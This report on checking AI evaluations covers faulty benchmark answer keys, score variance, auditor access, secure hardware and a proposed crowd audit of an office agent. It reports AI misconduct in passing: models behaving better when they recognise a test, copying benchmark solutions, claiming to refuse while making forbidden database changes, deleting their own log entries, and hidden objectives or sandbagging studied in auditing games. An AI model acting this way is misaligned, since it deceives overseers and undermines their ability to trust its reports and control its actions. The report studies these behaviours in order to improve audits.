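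Like mathlib, the collection soon had too few reviewers. Arcadia Impact reported that it had less than two thirds of the staff hours it needed to respond promptly to contributors. Some users didn't trust the code and repeated the quality checks themselves, which a shared collection should make unnecessary. Updates to other people's software could also change an evaluation's results without anyone noticing.

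Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 120 AI evaluations, stopped accepting code for new ones on 8 May 2026. Its *About the Register* explains that authors now keep the code in their own repositories and the collection links to it. Each link points to an exact version of the code. A script confirms that this version exists, and Claude checks that the code seems able to run, matches its description and does nothing malicious. Inspect Evals encourages authors to meet its old quality standards but no longer requires them to.

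The older evaluations are still in the shared code. According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, an AI reviews each proposed change before a person does, and contributors should give an evaluation a new version number if a change could affect its results. By November, only contributors approved in advance could propose changes. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) asks anyone else who finds a fault to send logs that show it.

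Mathlib couldn't split up like this, because its theorems depend on shared definitions. Evaluations hardly depend on each other, so they are easy to keep separate. But people discover a bad definition by building on it, and because they rarely build on evaluations, somebody has to check those for faults deliberately.

### Faulty questions and answer keys

An exact copy of an evaluation reproduces the mistakes in its questions and answers. SWE-bench Verified, until recently a standard test of programming ability, gives a model a description of a problem in a real software project and runs hidden tests on the model's fix. Three engineers had reviewed each task before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 tasks that one model often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them, or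 about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had serious flaws. In one task, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct fix that used another name failed.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Software flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. Some hidden tests were too strict, and others let incomplete fixes pass.

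The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3 percent. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70 percent. The best model must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, perhaps because the tests were lenient or because it had seen the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

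An outsider also audited the whole benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks are unsolvable. The author reported this to the project and got no reply. Anyone can find faults in a public benchmark, but fixing them depends on the maintainers.

Physics benchmarks have similar problems. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review apparent errors on six of them. The physicists decided whether the question or its official answer was faulty, the marking was wrong, or the model had really made a mistake:

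| Benchmark | Faulty question or answer | Wrong marking | Real model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Only 6 percent of the 308 cases were real model errors. In one marking error, the official answer for the tension in a rope was √6P/18 and the model gave P/(3√6). The two are equal, but the marking program compared how they were written and gave no credit.

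GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HLE-Physics, the physics part of a test called Humanity's Last Exam, rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent after the audit. The score rose because the physicists removed 86 faulty questions from the original 202. The number of answers marked correct fell slightly, from about 96 to about 91. The physicists had examined only questions that the model failed on every attempt in an earlier run. If an official answer was wrong and the model gave the same wrong answer, the question stayed in and the model got credit for it. The corrected score is probably much closer to the truth than the original, but it may be somewhat too high.

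Sometimes a model's answer reveals an error in the answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a numerical answer that is hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong. The experts who wrote the problems then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. In all these cases, Astra's answer was correct. Its final score was 49 out of 50, from a single run.

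When two parties separately reach an answer that nobody could guess, their agreement is good evidence that it is correct. The evidence is weaker when both might make the same mistake, and some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems. The paper describes rechecking solutions where Astra had seemed to be wrong, but an error that Astra shared with an expert would not have prompted a recheck.

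Auditors can avoid this bias by also reviewing answers that the benchmark marked as correct. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 attempts at tasks in which a model uses software tools. They disagreed with the official verdict in 92 cases, or 18.5 percent. Some models failed a task but were marked as passing, for example because an AI judge accepted a model's claim to have finished. The review took about 11 minutes of expert time per task, and many volunteers could easily share this work.

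Publishing an answer key makes such checks possible but also lets models learn the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could recall the official solution or exact details of the description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Keeping the key secret makes the checks harder. Ansari and colleagues didn't have the official solutions to CritPt, so their physicists derived their own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6 percent against the physicists' solutions on 56 of the problems with their original wording, compared with a published score of 32.3 percent on the full set of 70. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in marking, but they couldn't trace it question by question without the official solutions.

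### How far a score moves

Careful groups can often reproduce each other's scores closely. *dQwen3.5* (2026) compares 18 published scores with new measurements of the same models, and the median difference is about two points. Two scores on programming tests differed from the new measurements by roughly 13 points because the original teams used different settings to generate or process the answers.

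Prompts can have a much larger effect. In *Augur* (2026), one model scored 0 percent with a general prompt and 73 percent with the prompt it had been trained to expect. With the general prompt, the models chose actions outside the five permitted options. This is an extreme case with only 11 questions, but it shows that a very low score may reflect answer format. A contributor to Inspect Evals found something similar when repeating a biology benchmark. Amanfu (2026), in *ReconBench*, traced the main failure to mismatched answer formats, not to poor reasoning.

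An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that provides the model's tools, controls what it sees and determines when it retries. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from public leaderboards. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent with a standard harness and 55.4 percent with Anthropic's Claude Code. Six leading models differed by at most 4.9 points when they all used the standard harness, so changing the harness made a bigger difference than switching between these models.

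A different setup can also change how models rank. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four versions of the surrounding software on 15 online retail tasks. Switching versions changed the number of tasks a model completed by up to four, and it also changed the order of the models. There was only one attempt at each task, so some of this variation may be chance.

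Scores can vary widely between runs of the same evaluation. Vaghasiya and colleagues repeated one evaluation 23 times with the same model and setup and got scores from 57.9 to 76.8 percent, so someone who ran it only once could have published any of these scores. An AI judge graded the answers, and its grades varied between runs.

*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) therefore treats a score as depending on the model, the prompt, the test software and possibly the computer used. A score published without these details is like a theorem stated without its assumptions. Zhang and colleagues want researchers to disclose the test software and either keep it the same for every model or test each model with several versions.

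A comparison of two models is more precise when both answer the same questions and their results are compared question by question. Suppose one model gets 70 out of 100 right and another gets 76. If we treat the scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 6.3 points, so a 6-point lead could easily be due to chance. But if the second model was right on eight questions that the first got wrong, and wrong on only two that the first got right, the standard error falls to about 3.1 points. Other people can do this calculation only if the original evaluator publishes the result for each question, not just the totals.

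### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested, and it may then behave differently. Transluce's experiment showed that a model's answers can depend on who appears to be asking.

To measure this awareness, researchers have shown models a mixture of test and real conversations and asked which are which. Leading models do much better than chance, though they make mistakes. Researchers have also counted how often a model's written reasoning mentions that a task looks like a test, but this misses cases where the model recognizes a test without writing it down. When researchers suppressed the internal signals that seem to represent this recognition, some models misbehaved more often. These results suggest that ordinary tests can make a model look safer than it is, but they do not show how large the difference is in everyday use.

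Repeating an evaluation doesn't solve this problem. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, ten groups running the same test will all get the same reassuring result. Their agreement rules out careless mistakes but not a shared bias, just as two proof checkers can agree because they share a bug. Auditors learn more by making the test look more like ordinary use, or by studying records of real use, which usually requires the company's help.

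### Measuring a model that outsiders can't copy

Anyone who downloads an open model can compute a fingerprint of its files and confirm that others tested the same one, much as people confirmed in November 2026 that they all had the same export of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The leading companies keep their best models' parameters secret, so outsiders have to send questions to the companies' computers and can't easily tell which model answered or whether it has changed since the last test.

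One solution is to let selected auditors inside. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, with cost estimates that they call very uncertain:

| Level | What auditors can do | What they still have to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run their own tests on several versions of a model and interview key staff | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Repeat some of the company's own evaluations and check that customers get the model they tested | That their samples are representative and the company isn't deceiving them | $1 million or more |
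| 3 | Examine all models, logs and relevant decisions over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Check records with secure hardware and cryptography, and inspect sites without warning | That nobody has a way to cheat that the designers never thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level for all companies whose models are at most a year behind the best, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the first level achievable and thought the second could be ready by the middle of the year. The two highest levels might be ready in 2027 if people invested enough in the technology.

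The second level comes closest to repeating a measurement. An auditor who reruns a sample of the company's evaluations can find out whether the company reported only its best results. But the public has to trust the auditor, since nobody else can rerun the evaluations.

Secure hardware could reduce how much the company and the auditor have to trust each other. It works roughly like this:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a program that will run the test, and both inspect it.
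2. The company loads its encrypted model into a sealed part of a chip, called an enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted questions. Neither can read the other's data.
3. The chip runs the program and signs a statement, called an attestation, that ties the result to fingerprints of the program and the model.

Brundage and colleagues report that the nonprofit OpenMined has tried this kind of arrangement with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small systems that customers don't use. Size is an obstacle because an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, would need at least 13 chips, and the protection would have to cover the connections between them. People would also have to trust the chips' manufacturer, and make sure that nobody had tampered with the hardware and that the fingerprint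 belonged to the model customers use.

A cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust the chip. The company would publish a fingerprint of its model and, with each answer, a proof that this exact model produced it. Such proofs are possible partly because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables of 10,000 by 10,000 in the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications. Someone who already has the result can check it with a random list of 10,000 numbers. They multiply the list by the second table and then by the first, and compare that with the list multiplied by the result. This takes about 300 million multiplications, and if the result is wrong, the two lists will almost certainly differ.

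This simple test requires the checker to see the model's parameters. A zero-knowledge proof lets people check the calculation without seeing them, but producing one takes far more computing than running the model. The computing needed grows with the size of the model and the length of its answers, so it is a serious problem for long agent tasks on the largest models. Brundage and colleagues include cryptographic records only in their two highest levels.

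Even with a perfect proof of this kind, people would still have to trust that the company serves the same model to its customers and that the cryptography is sound. The proof also can't fix flaws in the evaluation. A proved score on SWE-Bench Pro would still come from a test in which about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, and a model could recognise the test.

### Audits required by law

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The audit rule applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation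 and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. WSGR Data Advisor reports that developers must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what they publish. The auditor must determine whether the developer substantially complied with the law's requirements for a safety framework, a company's written plan for managing serious risks.

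Cooley (2026) sees the law as part of a shift from making companies describe their safety measures to making them show that the measures work, and compares it with the European Union's Digital Services Act. That seems right, but a compliance audit is narrower than the task Brundage and colleagues describe. An auditor could confirm that a company ran the evaluations it had promised without rerunning any of them or checking their answer keys. If the framework relies on a faulty benchmark, the company can comply fully and still be wrong about what its model can do.

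The quality of the audits will also depend on who performs them. Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, says the law bars auditors who have a financial interest in the developer. But if developers pay for their own audits, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose rules to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and a separate body with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want funders to pay for independent checks of finished audits. According to Carahsoft, Illinois requires developers to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days, so outsiders there will have limited material for such checks.

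## A worked example: dividing the audit of one AI agent among many contributors

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that does office work in a customer database. The company claims that, for each of 200 kinds of task, the agent breaks a stated rule in fewer than one run in 1,000, where a run is one attempt at one task. No kernel can check this claim, and testing it takes far too many runs for one small team. A crowd could test it because the runs are separate.

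No published audit design seems to borrow from the collaborative proof projects. The closest is probably *TRUST* (2025), which proposes splitting a model's written reasoning into small steps that many auditors check in parallel. This helps judge single answers but doesn't measure how often an agent breaks a rule. The design below is original to this report and hasn't been tried.

### The rule and its judge

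In this example, the agent must not change a customer's record or reveal anything from it unless the task requires it. The organisers publish this rule before the first run, along with some borderline cases they have already decided, so people can object while both are still easy to change.

A program can look for forbidden changes by comparing the database before and after each run. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, used this method to test nine AI models on 20 office tasks. One family of models made a forbidden change while writing that it had refused. Anyone who read only the conversation would have recorded those runs as safe refusals.

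A program can't reliably tell whether an email reveals too much, so somebody has to read the agent's messages. At one minute per run, reading a million runs would take about 17,000 hours, so AI systems would do most of the reading, and people would check the flagged runs and a random sample of the rest.

The organisers also need rules for runs that go wrong. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) offers a good model. Its testers repeat a run if the test setup determined the outcome, and they never count a run as a pass when the graders disagree.

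### Listing the tasks

The 200 kinds might include changing an address, issuing a refund and merging duplicate accounts. They need separate tests because an average can hide a serious problem. In Khurdi's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 made a change without the required approval in 5 of 32 runs of one task, and did no damage in 192 runs of the other 19 tasks. It therefore failed in about 2 percent of all runs, but in 16 percent of the runs of that one task.

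The same thing can happen within a kind, so each kind needs many different versions of the task. Suppose one refund request in 500 always makes the agent break the rule, which is twice the claimed limit. If contributors write 100 refund requests and run each one 83 times, they have an 82 percent chance of seeing no failure in 8,300 runs, because they probably never wrote a request that triggers it. If they write 8,300 different requests and run each once, the chance is about one in 16 million. This example is extreme, since Khurdi found no task that caused damage every time, but repeating a task is still much weaker evidence than trying a new one.

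A crowd is well suited to writing varied tasks. Contributors can base them on real requests with the personal details removed, and a script can reject near-duplicates.

### How many runs

If the agent breaks the rule with probability ε in each run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses this formula to show that, at 95 percent confidence, ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 25.9 percent. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean runs.

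As an approximation, zero failures in n runs puts the failure rate below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication. By this rule, the audit would need 3,000 runs per kind, or 600,000 in all.

Three thousand clean runs are enough for any one kind but not for all 200 together. If the agent's true rate were one in 1,000 for every kind, about ten of the 200 would have 3,000 clean runs by luck. To keep the chance of even one such mistake below 5 percent, the organisers can divide that by 200, allowing 0.025 percent for each kind. This takes about 8,290 clean runs per kind, or 1.66 million in all.

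But hardly any agent could pass. To have an even chance of 1.66 million clean runs, it would need a failure rate of about one in 2.4 million, far better than the company claims. A fairer plan allows a few failures and makes up for them with more runs. The last column below is for an agent that breaks the rule once in 10,000 runs, ten times better than the claim requires:

| Failures allowed per kind | Runs per kind | Runs in all | Chance of passing a given kind |
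|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,290 | 1.66 million | 44% |
| 1 | 10,750 | 2.15 million | 71% |
| 5 | 18,350 | 3.67 million | 99% |

All three plans are equally strict with an agent that doesn't meet the claim. If a run costs ten cents, the third plan costs about $367,000, which is close to Brundage and colleagues' estimate for the cheapest level of company audit.

The organisers have to choose a plan in advance and say when anyone may repeat a test. If the company could discard failed tests of 3,000 runs and start again, an agent whose true rate is one in 1,000 would have a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

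### Handing out and recording the runs

The work could go like this:

1. A server creates batches of 100 runs. It gives each run a number and a task before anyone starts it.
2. A contributor claims a batch. The server takes it back if the contributor doesn't finish in time.
3. The contributor starts the agent on a fresh copy of a fictional customer database. Everything the agent sends or receives passes through a logging server that neither the agent nor the contributor controls.
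4. The server stores the log, the exact versions and settings, and the database before and after the run.
5. The comparison program checks the database, and two readers whom the server picks at random check the messages.

Numbering the runs in advance makes missing results visible. Otherwise contributors might report only the interesting runs, and nobody would know how many took place. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0 percent means little without the number of attempts and a rounding rule. The separate log matters because agents have sometimes deleted entries from their own logs, even without being told to (Theodoro, 2026, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*).

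Anyone can replay a stored run through the comparison program and get the same verdict, but running the agent again may give a different one, as in the red-teaming contests. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports that on 8 percent of questions, one model was right in some identical reruns and wrong in others, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

### Repeated work in BOINC and GIMPS

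Volunteer computing projects have long accepted results from strangers without a proof assistant. BOINC is software that lets scientists send calculations to volunteers' home computers. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, reports about 700,000 active devices. A project can send each job to two unrelated computers and accept the result if they agree. If they don't, BOINC sends the job to a third computer, and so on until enough results match.

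Repeating every job at least doubles the work, so BOINC tracks each computer's reliability. After enough confirmed results in a row, it repeats that computer's jobs only occasionally. The audit could do the same with its readers, since two of them can judge the same stored run.

Anderson also describes a way to cheat. When nearly every job has the same answer, a volunteer can return that answer without doing the work and will usually match the other result. The audit is very vulnerable to this, since a reader who marks every run "clean" without looking will be right more than 99 percent of the time. BOINC projects can ask for extra output that depends on the intermediate steps. The audit could similarly require readers to list which customer details each message contains, which a script can partly check.

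GIMPS, a volunteer search for very large primes of the form 2ᵖ − 1, found a way to check results that takes less computation than repeating each test. GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy* puts the error rate of its older tests at about 1.5 percent, even when the computer reported no serious problem. A second volunteer therefore repeated each test, usually about eight years later. Each test began from a number shifted by a random amount, so a software bug would almost never produce the same wrong answer twice.

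Since 2020, volunteers have sent a short proof with each result. The test consists mostly of squaring a number millions of times and keeping only the remainder after a division. The proof works by repeated halving:

1. The volunteer claims that a certain number of squarings turns x into y, and also reports z, the value halfway.
2. This gives two claims of half the length, from x to z and from z to y.
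3. A random number combines them into one claim of half the length. If the original claim was false, the combined claim should almost certainly be false too.
4. The process repeats until the remaining claim is short enough to check directly.

Eight halvings leave 1/256 of the squarings, or about 0.4 percent. GIMPS says checking a proof takes less than 0.5 percent of the work of repeating the test.

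GIMPS also says that these proofs "cannot be faked", but Hoffmann, Hubáček and colleagues disagree in *Certifying Giant Nonprimes*. They say that the proofs catch honest errors but that a malicious volunteer could get a giant prime rejected. The third step can fail if someone changes a result by a factor that disappears when squared, such as −1. The paper is more convincing than GIMPS's claim because it describes an explicit attack on a related prime search, and one of its authors, Krzysztof Pietrzak, invented the proof method GIMPS uses.

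Such an attack could make GIMPS miss a prime but not announce a false one, because GIMPS rechecks every claimed prime with several programs on different hardware. The audit has the same weakness, because contributors will examine a reported failure but few will recheck a run that somebody called clean.

### Planted failures

To find out how many failures the readers miss, the organisers can slip doctored records into the queue. If readers catch 15 of 20 planted failures, their detection rate is probably around 75 percent, but because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 51 to 91 percent.

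Missed failures make the agent look safer than it is, so the audit needs more runs. If readers catch 75 percent of failures, a true rate of one in 1,000 shows up as 0.75 in 1,000 on average. The plan that allows no failures then needs about 11,050 runs per kind instead of 8,290. If readers catch only 51 percent, it needs about 16,300. Planting a few hundred failures to measure how many readers catch would take much less work than running the agent millions of extra times to allow for the uncertainty.

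The calculation assumes that planted failures are as hard to notice as real ones. In software testing, Andrews (2005) found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real faults. If that also holds here, the audit will be stricter than necessary. Planted failures that are too easy would be worse, because careless readers would appear reliable.

The organisers could also test the whole process by secretly substituting an agent they had trained to break the rule once in 200 runs of certain tasks. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an earlier exercise of this kind, in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports another with only one team and ten models, which it says was too little to estimate a detection rate. A project with many teams could repeat such exercises often enough to estimate that rate.

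### Overlap between teams

Two teams can also estimate how many failures they missed by reading the same records separately and comparing their results. Suppose Team A finds 40 failures, Team B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Team B found half of Team A's failures, so it probably found about half of all failures, which would make the total about 60. Together the teams found 50 different failures, so they probably both missed about 10.

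Ecologists count animals this way and call it capture-recapture. Software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004).

The estimate is too low when both teams tend to miss the same failures. Suppose there are 100 failures, 40 of them in Portuguese messages that neither team can read. Among the other 60, Team A finds 40 and Team B finds 30, with 20 found by both, as before. The teams would again estimate that they had missed 10 failures, but they would have missed 50, and they could not detect the error from these three counts.

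AI readers can have blind spots this sharp. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared AI models with the security company Snyk's own scanner. Claude Opus 4.6 found every SQL injection flaw on the scanner's list but none of the insecure connection flaws. Two teams that both used this model would agree almost perfectly and conclude that they had missed nothing. Independent proof checkers can also share faults, but here the organisers would use the agreement itself to estimate what the teams had missed.

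More teams help somewhat. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no capture-recapture model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were then much too low. Theodoro used several logs to estimate how many of an agent's actions none of them had recorded. In a live test, the 95 percent interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, excluding 23 others that Theodoro had set aside. But in a simulation where the logs lost slightly more of the actions that one source could never record, the interval contained the true number only 19 percent of the time and was hardly any wider.

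I would therefore treat the overlap estimate as a minimum. The organisers should choose teams that differ in language, method and AI model. They should also plant failures of many types to see which ones each team misses, although they can't plant a type that nobody has thought of.

### Fake identities and collusion

In a Sybil attack, one person pretends to be many contributors. The audit is vulnerable to this because two readers who agree might be the same person. The company might do it to hide failures, and a competitor might do it to invent some. The BB(5) project could ignore this danger because Coq checked the proof regardless of who wrote it.

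Invented failures are a smaller problem than hidden ones, because anyone can check a reported failure against the stored record. To hide a failure in a message, a cheat has to control both of its readers. If the server picks readers at random, someone with 10 percent of the reading accounts will control both readers in about 1 percent of runs, and someone with half the accounts will control both in 25 percent. Contributors to the Equational Theories Project could choose their own tasks, but readers in the audit must not be allowed to, because a cheat could then choose both places on the same run.

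The organisers can make fake accounts harder to create and use:

- **Identity checks.** *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025) suggests combining simple checks, such as phone numbers, with digital identities from trusted issuers. Strict checks would exclude anonymous contributors like mxdys.
- **Voting patterns.** *Fortytwo* (2025) looks for pairs of participants who support each other more often than chance predicts. Honest readers who use the same AI model would also stand out, so a suspicious pair needs a closer look before anyone accuses them.
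- **Money.** In a later version of *TRUST* (2026), auditors must put down money before they can take part. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes unpredictable checks and holds back people's earnings until the time for checking has passed.

Suppose readers earn ten cents per run, one record in 50 contains a planted failure, and missing one costs $10. Someone who never reads anything loses an average of 20 cents per run in penalties, twice the pay, so this kind of cheating is unprofitable. But an honest reader who misses a quarter of the planted failures loses five cents per run, half the pay. It would be fairer to penalise only readers who do much worse than others over many records.

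Fines deter people who want to be paid for doing nothing, but they won't deter a company that could gain millions from a clean audit. The organisers should therefore also have people they know and trust reread a random sample.

### Publishing what remains open

A public page would show how many runs of each kind are finished, how many failures readers have confirmed and how many they still dispute. GIMPS publishes a similar tally, which has listed all exponents below about 80 million as tested and verified, and all those below about 140 million as tested at least once.

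The page should also estimate how likely the next run is to reveal a new type of failure. A classic estimate divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of runs. If a million runs have produced 30 types of failure, 12 of them only once, the chance is about 12 in a million. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often people check it and whenever they stop testing. The simplest version of the method assumes that the test tasks resemble real use and that people recognise every failure.

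### What a passing agent could still do

An agent that passes could still break the rule often. If customers use it 100,000 times a day and it breaks the rule just under once per 1,000 uses, it will do so nearly 100 times a day. It could also do harm that the rule doesn't mention, such as giving a customer wrong information.

The result would apply only to the 200 kinds of task on the list. In BB(5), a lemma guaranteed that the listed machines were enough, but nobody can prove that customers won't ask for something else. The agent might also behave better because it recognised the test. And if the company changed the model, the old runs would no longer be runs of the agent customers use.

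An attacker wouldn't choose tasks at random and could keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes the related point that, for dangerous tasks with many steps, a clean record of single attempts is weaker evidence about a long series of attempts, especially if the agent keeps its progress after each failure.

Skilled red-teaming can add evidence that random runs can't. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a campaign that would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 random prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much between a failure rate of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. But somebody has to measure the campaign's success rates on systems already known to be safe or unsafe.

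This design is impractical for much rarer failures. Showing that the agent breaks the rule in fewer than one run in a million would take 1.66 billion runs, even under the plan that allows no failures. For harms too rare to measure this way, Kaur thinks people should stop asking for bigger tests and demand other kinds of evidence.
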